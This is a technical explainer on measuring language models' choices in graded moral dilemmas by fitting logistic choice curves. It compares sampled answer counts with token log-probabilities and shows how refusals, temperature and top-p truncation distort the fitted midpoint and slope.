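# Fitting psychometric choice curves to language model answers in graded dilemmas

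## Graded dilemmas, repeated answers and the choice curve

A graded dilemma sets two values against each other and raises the stakes on one side in steps, while the rest of the story stays the same. Researchers put such dilemmas to language models to measure how much of one value it takes to outweigh another in the models' answers. They ask the same question many times at each step, count the answers and fit a curve to the counts. They summarize the curve with two numbers, the stakes at which the answers split evenly and how sharply the answers shift from one side to the other. Psychologists developed the technique in the nineteenth century to measure how well people can tell two weights apart, and economists later adapted it to study choices of occupation or means of transport.

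An ungraded dilemma gives much less information than a graded one. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses DailyDilemmas, a collection of 1,360 everyday moral problems that lists the values associated with each of two actions. In one, Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. Disclosure is associated with values including honesty, courage and compassion, and silence with independence and privacy. If a model recommends disclosure, a researcher learns which set of values it favored in Emma's case, but cannot tell how strongly it favored them or what would have changed its answer.

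*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) posed graded dilemmas to six language models, offering them sums between €0.10 and €1,000 for putting up with lost time, extra distance, hunger or pain. It made each offer five times and took the share of acceptances as the probability that the model accepts. It then fitted an S-shaped curve and defined the price of the inconvenience as the sum at which acceptance reaches one half. The overall price was €4.56 for an hour of time and €192.96 for pain at the 50 percent level.

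In a simpler dilemma, an assistant has promised a user to keep something confidential, and breaking the promise would spare N people a broken arm. The researcher sets N, the stakes level, to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 in turn and leaves the rest of the prompt (the text given to the model) unchanged. In each run (one independent generation of an answer), the researcher records whether the answer is to break or keep the promise. Each level is twice the one before, so it is convenient to count in doublings using log2(N), which goes from 0 to 6 in equal steps.

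### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a likelier continuation of the text so far. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

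P(token i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

A separate routine, the sampler, draws one token at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text, then the process repeats. Two runs of the same prompt therefore start from the same scores (small numerical effects aside) but can produce different text from the first token on. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) define a language model as a mapping from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses, and treat repeated responses as independent draws from that distribution.

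Suppose that at N = 4 the model has to reply with a single word, and that only "break" and "keep" have scores high enough to matter. Let the scores be 11.2 and 12.4. With two candidates the softmax formula reduces to

P(break) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_break − s_keep)))

which gives 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 0.23. Only the gap between the scores counts; 1.2 and 2.4 would have given the same result. The gap, here −1.2, equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one option divided by the probability of the other. Sampling settings, above all the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the draw, can stretch or shrink it.

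Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. This complicates the calculation, because an early draw can change the rest of the reasoning and so change the scores that "break" and "keep" receive at the end. The chance of either answer is an average over all the possible courses of reasoning.

### From counts to a curve

The choice probability is the chance that a model picks a stated option, given a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings. Its estimate is the fraction of repeated runs in which the model picks that option. If 5 of 20 runs at N = 4 end in a broken promise, the estimate is 0.25. The standard justification, given by McFadden (1976) in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, is that relative frequencies approach the underlying probabilities as the number of repetitions grows without limit. Estimates from few runs are coarse. With five runs per offer, the frequencies in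 *Cash or Comfort?* can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

Sometimes a model's answers hardly vary. In a stock-trading task in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models took the option with the higher expected value at least 99 percent of the time in most conditions, and only one condition produced appreciable variability. One likely cause, described by Cai and Zheng, is that training on human preferences can push a model towards the response that the majority likes, until it produces that response almost every time.

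Where answers vary, plotting the choice probability against the stakes level gives the choice curve, which psychologists call a psychometric function or psychometric curve. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, describes it as a typically S-shaped plot of the frequency of a particular response against the strength of a stimulus.

Let the true curve for the promise dilemma be

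log-odds of breaking the promise = −3.6 + 1.2 × log2(N)

Turning the log-odds back into probabilities gives the following values.

| People spared (N) | Doublings, log2(N) | Log-odds | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3.6 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.4 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 6 | 3.6 | 0.97 |

This is a logistic curve, defined by its midpoint and slope. The midpoint is where the log-odds are zero, at 3.6 / 1.2 = 3 doublings, or N = 8. Because the curve runs from 0 to 1, its midpoint is also the 50 percent point, the stakes level at which the model breaks the promise in half of all runs. Whether that makes eight broken arms worth exactly one broken promise is a separate question. The slope is 1.2 per doubling of N, so each doubling multiplies the odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

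Each doubling of N adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting point. Going from 8 people to 16 raises the choice probability by 0.27, while going from 32 to 64 raises it by just over 0.05. The slope also determines how much the stakes must grow for the model to go from breaking the promise a quarter of the time to three quarters of the time. With a slope of 1.2 per doubling, N must rise from about 4 to about 15. With a slope of 2.4 and the same midpoint, N must rise only from about 6 to about 11.

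The logistic function is one of two common link functions, the S-shaped functions that turn a straight-line score into a probability. The other is the cumulative normal distribution, written Φ, and a curve that uses it is a probit curve:

P(break) = Φ((log2(N) − m) / σ)

Here m is the midpoint and σ is the standard deviation of a bell curve, which takes the place of the slope, except that a larger σ makes the choice curve flatter. With m = 3 and σ = 1.42 doublings, the probit curve gives 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98 at N = 16, 32 and 64, while the logistic curve gives 0.77, 0.92 and 0.97. It would take a great many runs to tell the two apart, so the choice of link matters little for the promise dilemma. The two functions do, however, come from different theories of why a chooser's answers vary.

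### What earlier theories took the randomness to be

The oldest of these theories comes from psychophysics, the measurement of sensation against physical stimuli, which the German scientist Gustav Theodor Fechner founded. In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), he started from Weber's law, under which equal relative increases in a stimulus produce equal increases in sensation, so a step from 10 to 11 adds as much sensation as a step from 100 to 110. Adding up such steps gave him a logarithmic formula in which sensation starts from zero at a threshold, the weakest stimulus a person notices. The doubling scale in the promise dilemma is based on this idea, though a model's scores may not respond to ratios.

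Fechner also had people compare two weights over and over and counted how often they were right. According to Cattell's 1893 paper *On Errors of Observation*, Fechner was the first to apply the mathematics of the normal curve to such counts. But Fechner kept a threshold for differences too. In about a seventh of his trials he could not say which weight was heavier, and he held that in those cases no difference had reached consciousness. Cattell and his colleague Fullerton tested this by making their observers guess. In a series of 3,000 trials, the observers were in doubt 23 percent of the time, and their guesses were right 62.5 percent of the time, about what normally distributed error predicts if there is no threshold. On this evidence, the chance of a correct answer rises smoothly with the difference, and any "just noticeable" difference is a point someone picks on the curve. Cattell attributed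 the randomness to error in perceiving, because lights and sounds never recur exactly, sense organs tire and recover, and attention wanders.

In a weight experiment there is a fact of the matter about which weight is heavier. A dilemma has no such fact to check answers against, and it was the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone who made the method work without one. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), observed that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions gives different verdicts. He inferred that each specimen sets off an inner response that fluctuates, and he declined to say whether this response was "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical". He then defined the scale of excellence as the spacing on which the fluctuations follow a normal curve. In the simplest of his five cases, where the fluctuations are independent and equally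 wide for every specimen, the distance between two specimens is

S1 − S2 = 1.4142 × x12

where x12 is the normal deviate that corresponds to the share of judgments in favour of the first specimen. A share of 0.77 has a deviate of 0.74 and so puts the two specimens about one unit apart, the unit being the standard deviation of a single specimen's fluctuations.

This calculation does not require a right answer. Thurstone's companion paper *Three Psychophysical Laws* calls the shares "merely proportions of similar judgments", and *The Measurement of Value* recounts how he later scaled the seriousness of criminal offences in the same way. The noise in those judgments comes from valuing rather than perceiving. Thurstone's basic case also fits a language model rather well, because one observer judges the same pair often enough to yield a proportion. Extending the law to a group of people who each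 judge once required the further assumption that opinions across the group also follow a normal curve.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce did not assume an inner process. His choice axiom of 1959 is, roughly, that the odds between two options stay the same when more options are added. It follows that each option has a positive strength v, and that the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all the available options. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, explains that the axiom constrains only probabilities that an experimenter can observe, and that Luce himself published a table in which its predictions for pairs of options are virtually identical to those of Thurstone's simplest case. This is the same near-agreement as that between the logistic and probit curves above.

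If each strength is written as e raised to a score, Luce's rule becomes the softmax formula. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that neuroscientists call the rule softmax, and that every logistic regression on choices between discrete options assumes it. Softmax makes the choice probability a logistic function of the gap between two scores. A language model's choice curve over stakes is also logistic only if that gap grows by the same amount with every doubling of N, which is an assumption about the model that the data may contradict.

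Economics supplied another account, the random utility model, which McFadden developed in the 1970s. Each option has a utility U = V + ε, where V is an average that depends on measured attributes and ε is a random part. The chooser always takes the option with the highest U. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular skewed bell curve, the double exponential distribution, the choice probabilities obey Luce's rule exactly. The chooser need not be erratic, because the randomness can stand for causes that the observer cannot see. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he had started from a population with a distribution of tastes and a tipping point at which people switch from one alternative to another. He also pointed out that one person who draws a new utility function on each occasion is formally equivalent to many people with fixed utility functions who each choose once,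 so an observer cannot tell the two apart from choice frequencies alone.

### Randomness from a sampler

What a curve measures depends on which account is right. Zhang notes that a person may reject an option because it is unattractive or because they assessed it badly, and the choice frequencies look alike in both cases. In *Lesson 2*, a tutorial in the documentation for bauer, software for modelling perception and choice, 64 people chose between a sure payoff and a gamble with a 55 percent chance of winning. A risk-neutral chooser would switch to the gamble once its prize was more than 1.82 times the sure payoff, so a curve that crosses one half at a higher ratio looks like risk aversion. *Lesson 2* attributes such shifts to imprecise perception of the amounts, which would make them a distortion rather than a preference.

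In a language model, the noise comes from the sampler. Drawing a token from softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding an independent double exponential random number to every token's score and taking the highest total. A model that answers in one token therefore fits McFadden's equations exactly, with the scores as V and the sampler's random numbers as ε. But those random numbers come from outside the network, after it has finished processing the prompt, and an engineer can change their weight relative to the scores with a single setting. The frequency of 0.23 at N = 4 is a score gap of −1.2 passed through a known formula, so it need not mean that anything in the model wavered between the promise and the four broken arms. When the model reasons first, the case is closer to Thurstone's, because different runs may weigh the two sides differently, although it was the sampler that made the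 runs diverge.

The gap itself is a property of the trained model and changes with N, so the curve gives some information about how the answers depend on the stakes. How much of the 1.2 per doubling reflects the strength of a preference, and how much reflects the sampler?

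## Reading a choice probability from samples or from token probabilities

A researcher can estimate a model's choice probability by sampling many answers and counting how often each choice appears. Many systems also return the token probabilities used for sampling, which let the researcher read the choice probability directly, without sampling the final answer. The method of obtaining the choice probability is called the readout. Counting works with any model but takes many runs. Reading token probabilities can take only one run, but it relies on assumptions about where and how the answer appears in the text, and some leading models do not return these probabilities.

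### Two ways to get 0.23

With n runs at one stakes level and a true choice probability of p, the standard error of the counted share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

In the promise dilemma, p is 0.23 at N = 4, so the standard error is 0.094 with 20 runs and 0.013 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many runs at each of the seven stakes levels.

To read token probabilities, the researcher asks the system to send log-probabilities along with the reply. These are the natural logarithms of the softmax probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position. Suppose that the model replies with one word, and that the list for that word at N = 4 gives −1.56 for "break" and −0.36 for "keep". Raising e to these powers gives probabilities of 0.21 and 0.70. The other 0.09 belongs to tokens such as "I" or "It", with which the model might have begun a longer reply. Rescaling the two options so that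 they sum to one gives

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.70) = 0.23

The log-odds do not even need the rescaling, because they are just the difference between the two log-probabilities, −1.56 + 0.36 = −1.20.

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, define both readouts in a way that also covers replies where the answer comes later. They work in marketing and use language models to simulate shoppers. Their definitions start from the answer token (they call it the "pivot token"), the first generated token that settles which of the available options the model picks. In the reply "I would choose to keep the promise", it is "keep". If an option's name takes several tokens, they use the shortest opening sequence that identifies it. The "model choice" in a run is the option that this token names. The "model belief" is the set of probabilities at the same position, rescaled over the options:

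b(j) = P(j) / Σ_k P(k)

Here P(j) is the probability of option j at the answer token's position, and the sum runs over all the options. "Belief" is only a label for a rescaled output probability, and the definition does not depend on whether models have beliefs.

Sun and Zhang use two price cuts to show that when a model always gives its more likely answer, a single answer doesn't reveal how much the choice probability changed. One cut raises the probability of choosing the cheaper brand from 0.49 to 0.51, which flips the answer. The other raises it from 0.01 to 0.49, a far larger change, but the answer stays the same.

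### Why the readouts agree on average

If the model answers in one word, the two readouts agree, since the counts are draws from the probabilities that the system returns. Their agreement is less obvious when the model writes something before answering. That text differs from run to run, so the answer token appears in different positions, and its probabilities depend on the text before it.

Sun and Zhang prove that the averages still match under unbiased sampling, which means that the sampler draws every token in proportion to its probability. In practice this requires a temperature of 1 and a sampler that leaves no tokens out. Take one run and stop it just before the answer token. Given the text so far, and given that the next token will name an option, the chance that it names "break" is P(break) / (P(break) + P(keep)). That is the run's model belief. Now average over all the texts that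 could have come before the answer, weighting each by how often the sampler produces it:

E[b(break)] = E[Pr(break | text so far)] = Pr(break)

The last step uses the law of total expectation, by which averaging a conditional probability over all the conditions gives the overall probability. So the mean of the rescaled token probabilities equals the value that the share of "break" answers approaches as the researcher samples more answers.

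Suppose that at N = 4 the model writes one sentence before it answers. In half of the runs this sentence is mainly about the promise, and "break" then has a rescaled probability of 0.05. In the other half it is mainly about the injuries, and the probability is 0.41. The mean is 0.23, the same as in the one-word case. But a single run gives either 0.05 or 0.41, so estimating the mean now takes more than one run.

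Token probabilities still have the lower variance. Sun and Zhang show this with an identity:

Var(choice) = Var(b) + E[b(1 − b)]

The last term is the noise that the final draw adds, and it is never negative. In the example with one sentence of reasoning, the variance of a single answer is 0.177, with 0.032 from differences between the texts and 0.145 from the final draw. Counting answers therefore needs about 5.5 times as many runs as reading probabilities for the same accuracy. With a one-word answer, Var(b) is zero, and a single reading gives the exact value. Reading probabilities has no advantage if the text before the answer always determines the answer, so that b is 0 or 1 in every run. Sun and Zhang also show that, in large samples, the results hold for quantities that depend smoothly on the probabilities, such as the coefficients of a fitted curve.

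### How much the token readout saves

To measure the saving in practice, Sun and Zhang had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers and neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers rose from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps, giving 16 prompts. Each prompt also described both brands, because without descriptions the model tended simply to compare prices. Sun and Zhang ran each prompt 1,000 times at temperature 1 and recorded the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The model usually wrote a few words before naming a brand, and the answer token came at about the sixth position on average.

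With all 1,000 runs per price, the demand curves from the two readouts were almost indistinguishable, as the proof requires. But the variance of individual readings, averaged over the 16 prices, was 0.1109 for the answers and 0.0046 for the token probabilities, a ratio of about 24.

Sun and Zhang then fitted a multinomial logit, which extends the logistic curve to more than two options, to 13 of the 16 prices and kept the other three to test predictions. They mainly wanted to estimate the price coefficient, the change in utility for each extra cent, which corresponds to the slope in the promise dilemma. Fitting the model to counts of all 13,000 answers gave a coefficient of −0.463. They repeated the fit on smaller random samples, 1,000 of each size, and got the following average estimates.

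| Runs per price | Coefficient from token probabilities | Coefficient from counted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.468 | −8.754 |
| 2 | −0.466 | −0.846 |
| 3 | −0.465 | −0.549 |
| 100 | −0.463 | −0.464 |
| 1,000 | −0.463 | −0.463 |

The estimate of −8.754 is almost 19 times too large in magnitude. The likely reason is that a sample with only one answer per price can easily show Pampers at every price up to some point and Huggies at every price above it. The steeper the curve, the better it fits such data, so the fitting routine stops at some arbitrary large number. Token probabilities avoid this problem because they change gradually with the price even when the answers switch abruptly.

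Sun and Zhang needed 5 runs per price with token probabilities, and 93 with counts of sampled answers, to get within 10 percent of the true coefficient with 95 percent confidence. To get within 5 percent, they needed 16 and 383. By 100 runs per price, token probabilities no longer predicted the held-out prices better than counts.

I would expect the saving to be smaller for many dilemmas.

 

GPT-4o wrote only a few words before naming a brand, and the small variance of 0.0046 means that those words hardly affected the choice. If a model reasons through a moral problem first, that reasoning may almost determine the answer before the model reaches the answer token. Reading the token probabilities would then remove little noise.

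### Probability outside the two options

Rescaling at the first token treats the missing 0.09 in the promise dilemma as if it did not exist. Yet in 9 percent of runs the model would begin with "I" or "It", carry on, and give its answer a few words later. If q is the share of those runs that end in a broken promise, the true choice probability is

0.21 + 0.09q

This lies between 0.21 and 0.30, and the rescaled figure of 0.23 is right only if the longer replies break the promise about as often as the short ones do. The possible error is modest because only 0.09 of the probability falls outside the options. If 0.60 did, the rescaled figure would look just as precise but mean very little, so it is worth recording the options' total probability before rescaling. Sun and Zhang's method avoids the problem by reading each run at its own answer token, wherever it appears in the reply.

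A related difficulty is that systems often return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. The models answered with a digit from 1 to 7, and Wang and Koch rescaled the first-token probabilities of the seven digits to sum to 1. For GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, they could get only the top five tokens, but they checked that those tokens covered more than 99 percent of the probability on the digits. They gave any missing digit a log-probability of −100, which makes its probability effectively zero.

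That is harmless when the analysis uses probabilities, as theirs did. On the log-odds scale, a single value near −100 at the lowest stakes level would ruin a straight-line fit by outweighing all the other values. A researcher knows only that a missing option was no more likely than the last token on the list.

The lists usually cover nearly all of the probability. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025) examined 180,000 tokens from the open-weight model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found that the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001. A short list is most likely to leave out an option at the extremes of a choice curve, where one option is rare by design.

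An option can also have several spellings, such as "break", "Break" and "break" with a space before it, which models treat as different tokens. In the diaper experiment, the answer token for Pampers, after the marks for bold type, was usually "P", but in 151 of the 16,000 replies it was "Pamp". Suppose that the 0.21 for "break" consists of 0.15 for the lower-case form and 0.06 for the capitalized one, while "keep" has only one form. A researcher who overlooks the capitalized form gets 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.18, instead of the correct 0.23. If the split is the same at every stakes level, the slope doesn't change, but the midpoint moves from 8 people to nearly 10. Researchers can avoid this error by adding up the probabilities of all the spellings of each option before rescaling. Labelling the options A and B leaves fewer spellings to look for, but risks position bias, a tendency to pick an option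 because of its label or place.

### Refusals that grow with the stakes

A model sometimes declines to choose. With samples, one can drop these runs and compute the share of "break" among the rest. The token readout does much the same automatically, because the rescaling discards the probability of a refusal's opening words. Whether excluding refusals matters depends on which answers they replace.

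Let r_break be the refusal rate among runs that would otherwise have ended in "break", and r_keep the rate among those that would have ended in "keep". Among the answered runs, the log-odds are then

log-odds without refusals + ln[(1 − r_break) / (1 − r_keep)]

If the two rates are equal, the extra term is zero and dropping the refusals only reduces the amount of data. If they differ by the same amount at every stakes level, the midpoint shifts. If the difference grows with the stakes, the slope changes too.

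For example, suppose that refusals replace only "break" answers, and that they become commoner as N rises.

| People spared (N) | Refusal rate among would-be "break" runs | "Break" share without refusals | "Break" share of answered runs | "Break" share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 40% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 60% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 80% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.19 |

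The answered runs still form an S-shaped curve, but the 50 percent point has moved from 8 people to between 9 and 10. From N = 8 to N = 64, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.74 per doubling instead of the true 1.2. The answered runs alone would not reveal this error. The curve describes only the runs in which the model answered, which are 22 percent of all runs at N = 64.

An assistant that refuses to decide does not disclose the secret, so in practice it keeps the promise. If refusals count as "keep", the last column applies, and the curve rises a little, falls again and never reaches one half. That column may suit a researcher studying what the model would do better than one studying how it weighs the two values. Researchers could also treat refusal as a third option, like "neither" in the diaper experiment. Whichever treatment they choose, readers need the refusal rate at each stakes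 level to judge the result. Readers can then calculate the range of possible "break" shares, which at N = 16 runs from 0.46 if every refusal counts as "keep" to 0.77 if every refusal counts as "break".

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Reading the choice from the first token is reliable only if that token determines the answer. In the promise dilemma, a reply whose first token is "Break" might read in full, "Breaking a confidence is a serious matter, so the assistant should keep it." The token readout would count this as breaking the promise, even though the full reply recommends keeping it.

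A strict instruction to reply with one word makes such cases rarer, but it also changes the task, because the model can no longer write anything before answering. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) had models match 709 fables with their morals by naming a letter. They took the first generated token as the answer and report that, for open models, the probabilities of the option tokens gave equivalent results. This supports using either method of reading the first token, but it doesn't show whether the models would have reached the same answers in prose. Format clearly mattered elsewhere in the study, where even the best models contradicted their earlier answers in roughly 20 percent of cases when asked whether a given moral was true or false.

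Because the two readouts provably agree when the token readout's assumptions hold, a researcher can test those assumptions by letting the model write freely at two or three stakes levels, classifying the full replies, and comparing the share of each choice with its token probability. If they differ by more than sampling error, at least one assumption has failed.

Token probabilities are harder to use with models that reason before they answer, because each probability is conditional on a single chain of reasoning. Sun and Zhang add that a provider may hide the reasoning, and that a model may go back and forth between the options before it decides, which makes the answer token hard to locate. Asking for the decision first makes the token easy to locate, but they warn that this may miss important branching points in the reasoning. The resulting curve describes how the model answers without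 deliberating, which may differ from how it answers in use.

### What providers return in late 2026

With OpenAI's strongest models, researchers mostly can no longer choose between samples and token probabilities. According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, requests must leave out log-probabilities and temperature unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so researchers can only sample answers and count them, at whatever temperature OpenAI uses. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer it.

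An API that accepts requests for log-probabilities may still not return useful ones. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several earlier models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five top tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the sampled token but gave a server error when users asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives. Another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports empty lists whenever the request forced the answer into a fixed data format. This is a drawback because forcing the format is an obvious way to keep the model from putting probability on tokens outside the options.

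Even the sampled token's log-probability alone is somewhat useful. If the model answers "keep" with probability 0.70, the probability of "break" is at most 0.30. With one-word answers, the researcher can get both probabilities by repeating the prompt until each option has come up once.

Access to log-probabilities varies among other providers. Wang and Koch could not get them for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they sampled 20 answers per dilemma at temperature 1, which makes each estimate a multiple of 0.05. For Google's Gemini, access has depended on the interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash when using an interface for OpenAI-style requests, and a forum reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support log-probabilities. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can read the scores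 for every token in the vocabulary.

A new kind of product returns probabilities instead of text. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of a service, built on GPT-6 Luna, for questions with a bounded set of answers. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, shows it returning a probability for a yes-or-no question and notes that it also handles multiple-choice questions and scores. Such "decision models" seem ideal for graded dilemmas, since researchers don't have to find the answer token or add up the probabilities of its different spellings.

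It is less clear what decision models' probabilities mean. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, treat them as scores whose cut-off needs tuning. They point out that a model could separate faulty cases from sound ones perfectly without ever reaching 0.50, by giving every faulty case 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. Sun and Zhang's proof does not help here, because it concerns probabilities from which a sampler draws an answer. Unless someone compares a decision model's scores with counted answers, we can't assume that a curve fitted to those scores shows choice probabilities, or that it crosses 0.5 where a model that writes its answers would split evenly.

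### Identical calls and different temperatures

Returned probabilities can also vary between identical requests. Landes (2026), in *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem*, asked the decision model Jev whether to divert a trolley from five people to its own server. Three identical calls gave probabilities of 0.69, 0.67 and 0.72. In another version, in which Jev could push the server off a footbridge, the probabilities were 0.55, 0.50 and 0.51, so the recorded choice changed between calls. The spread in the first version is about 0.24 in log-odds, equivalent to a fifth of a doubling of N in the promise dilemma. Rewording the question and reordering its parts had a much larger effect, lowering Jev's probabilities to between 0.36 and 0.41, but the spread between identical calls could still blur a steep curve.

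Sun and Zhang also found that GPT-4o's token probabilities varied between runs of the same prompt, even at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the most likely token. They suggest that the cause may be internal to OpenAI's interface. It is therefore safer to average the probabilities from a few runs than to rely on one.

Temperature can also make the two readouts differ. According to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, typically compute log-probabilities from the raw scores, whatever temperature the sampler uses. In the promise dilemma, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 doubles the score gap at N = 4 from −1.2 to −2.4. Counting sampled answers then gives a probability of 0.08, while the returned log-probabilities still give 0.23. Both figures are correct, but they describe different distributions. A researcher who counts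 answers for one model and reads token probabilities for another could therefore mistake this discrepancy for a difference in the models' values. Wang and Koch avoided this problem by sampling Claude at temperature 1, where the two distributions are the same.

Other sampler settings can have the same effect. One user in the OpenAI forum thread suspected that the GPT-5 series used a fixed "top-p" of 0.98, meaning the sampler draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 98 percent of the probability. An option with a probability of 0.01 might then appear in the log-probabilities but never in the counts, however many samples the researcher drew.

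A researcher can check whether a system reports log-probabilities from before or after temperature scaling by sending the same question with a one-word answer at two temperatures. If the log-probabilities barely change, they come from the raw scores, and dividing the log-odds by the sampling temperature gives the log-odds that repeated sampling would approach. This conversion fails when the model writes other text before its answer, because temperature also affects that text.

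## How sampling temperature changes the curve

The slope of 1.2 per doubling in the promise dilemma applies at a temperature of 1. Temperature divides the token scores before a token is sampled, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can change the curve without retraining the model. If the answer is a single word, changing the temperature makes the curve steeper or flatter but doesn't move the 50 percent point. If the model writes anything before it answers, the 50 percent point can also move in either direction.

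### One-word answers

At temperature T, the softmax formula becomes

P(token i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Dividing the probability of "break" by that of "keep" cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

log-odds = (s_break − s_keep) / T

The same division applies at every stakes level, so the whole curve for the promise dilemma is

log-odds of breaking the promise = (−3.6 + 1.2 × log2(N)) / T

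The slope is 1.2 / T per doubling, so it is 2.4 at T = 0.5 and 0.6 at T = 2. The log-odds are zero when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens at N = 8 at every temperature.

| People spared (N) | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 8 | tie | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
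| 32 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

At T = 2, the model breaks the promise a quarter of the time when N is about 2 and three quarters of the time when N is about 28. At T = 0.5, the same change happens between N of about 6 and 11. A reader who saw the two curves without their temperatures might think they came from different models, one hesitant and one decisive.

At T = 0, where the sampler always picks the likeliest token, the curve is a step at N = 8. The two scores are equal at that point, so tiny numerical differences determine the answer. Such data place the switch between two stakes levels, but no finite slope fits them best.

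High temperatures cause a different problem. Moslonka and colleagues note that as T grows without limit, every token's probability approaches one divided by the vocabulary size, which is 131,072 tokens for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Long before that, the model starts to choose tokens other than the two options. At N = 4, tokens other than "break" and "keep" had a combined probability of 0.09. If that is nine tokens with 0.01 each, their combined probability rises to 0.41 at T = 2 and falls to 0.002 at T = 0.5. The log-odds between "break" and "keep" still follow the rule, but at T = 2 about two fifths of the runs would begin with another token.

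The rule also assumes that each option has only one token. Suppose again that the model spells one option two ways, and that at T = 1 "break" gets five sevenths of that option's probability and "Break" gets two sevenths. The other option, "keep", has one spelling. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of individual tokens, which favours the option with more tokens. At T = 2, the 50 percent point falls from 8 people to between 5 and 6. At T = 0.5 it rises to about 9, and as T approaches zero it approaches 9.7, because the probability of "Break" approaches zero. Adding up the spellings gives the right answer at T = 1, but it does not undo this shift in counts taken at another temperature.

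### What top-p and top-k remove

Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. A top-p limit keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of p, and a top-k limit keeps the k most likely tokens.

With two options and one-word answers, top-p removes the less likely option when the other has a probability of at least p, which means the log-odds are at least ln(p / (1 − p)) away from zero. For p = 0.95 this limit is 2.94, which the promise dilemma reaches about two and a half doublings on either side of N = 8. The model therefore never breaks the promise for one person and always breaks it for 64, although the untruncated probabilities are 0.03 and 0.97. The probabilities at the five levels in between don't change. With p = 0.90, the probabilities at N = 2 and N = 32 also become 0 and 1.

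The 50 percent point stays at 8, but a logistic curve fitted to the truncated data is too steep. With equal numbers of runs at all seven levels, and ignoring sampling error, the fitted slope is about 1.3 per doubling for p = 0.95 and about 1.7 for p = 0.90, instead of 1.2. One forum user suspected that the GPT-5 series uses p = 0.98, which would not truncate any of the seven levels at T = 1.

Many samplers apply the temperature before the top-p limit. In that case, lowering the temperature pushes the likelier option over the limit at less extreme stakes, so an option that survives at a higher temperature may be removed at T = 0.5. With one-word answers, top-k is usually less likely to remove an option. Moslonka and colleagues sampled with k = 50, so an option would disappear only if at least fifty other tokens were likelier. With k = 1, the sampler behaves as it does at T = 0.

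### When the model writes before it answers

Suppose that at one stakes level a model opens its reply in one of two ways. With probability 0.6 it begins by discussing the user's right to confidentiality, and then breaks the promise with probability 0.3. With probability 0.4 it begins with the outcomes for the injured people, and then breaks the promise with probability 0.95. Overall it breaks the promise in

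0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.56

of runs at T = 1. Now lower the temperature to 0.5, and treat the opening and the answer as one draw each. Dividing the scores by 0.5 has the effect of squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. The rights framing rises from 0.6 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. After it, the chance of breaking the promise falls from 0.3 to 0.16. After the outcomes framing, it rises from 0.95 to nearly 1. The total is

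0.69 × 0.16 + 0.31 × 1.00 = 0.41

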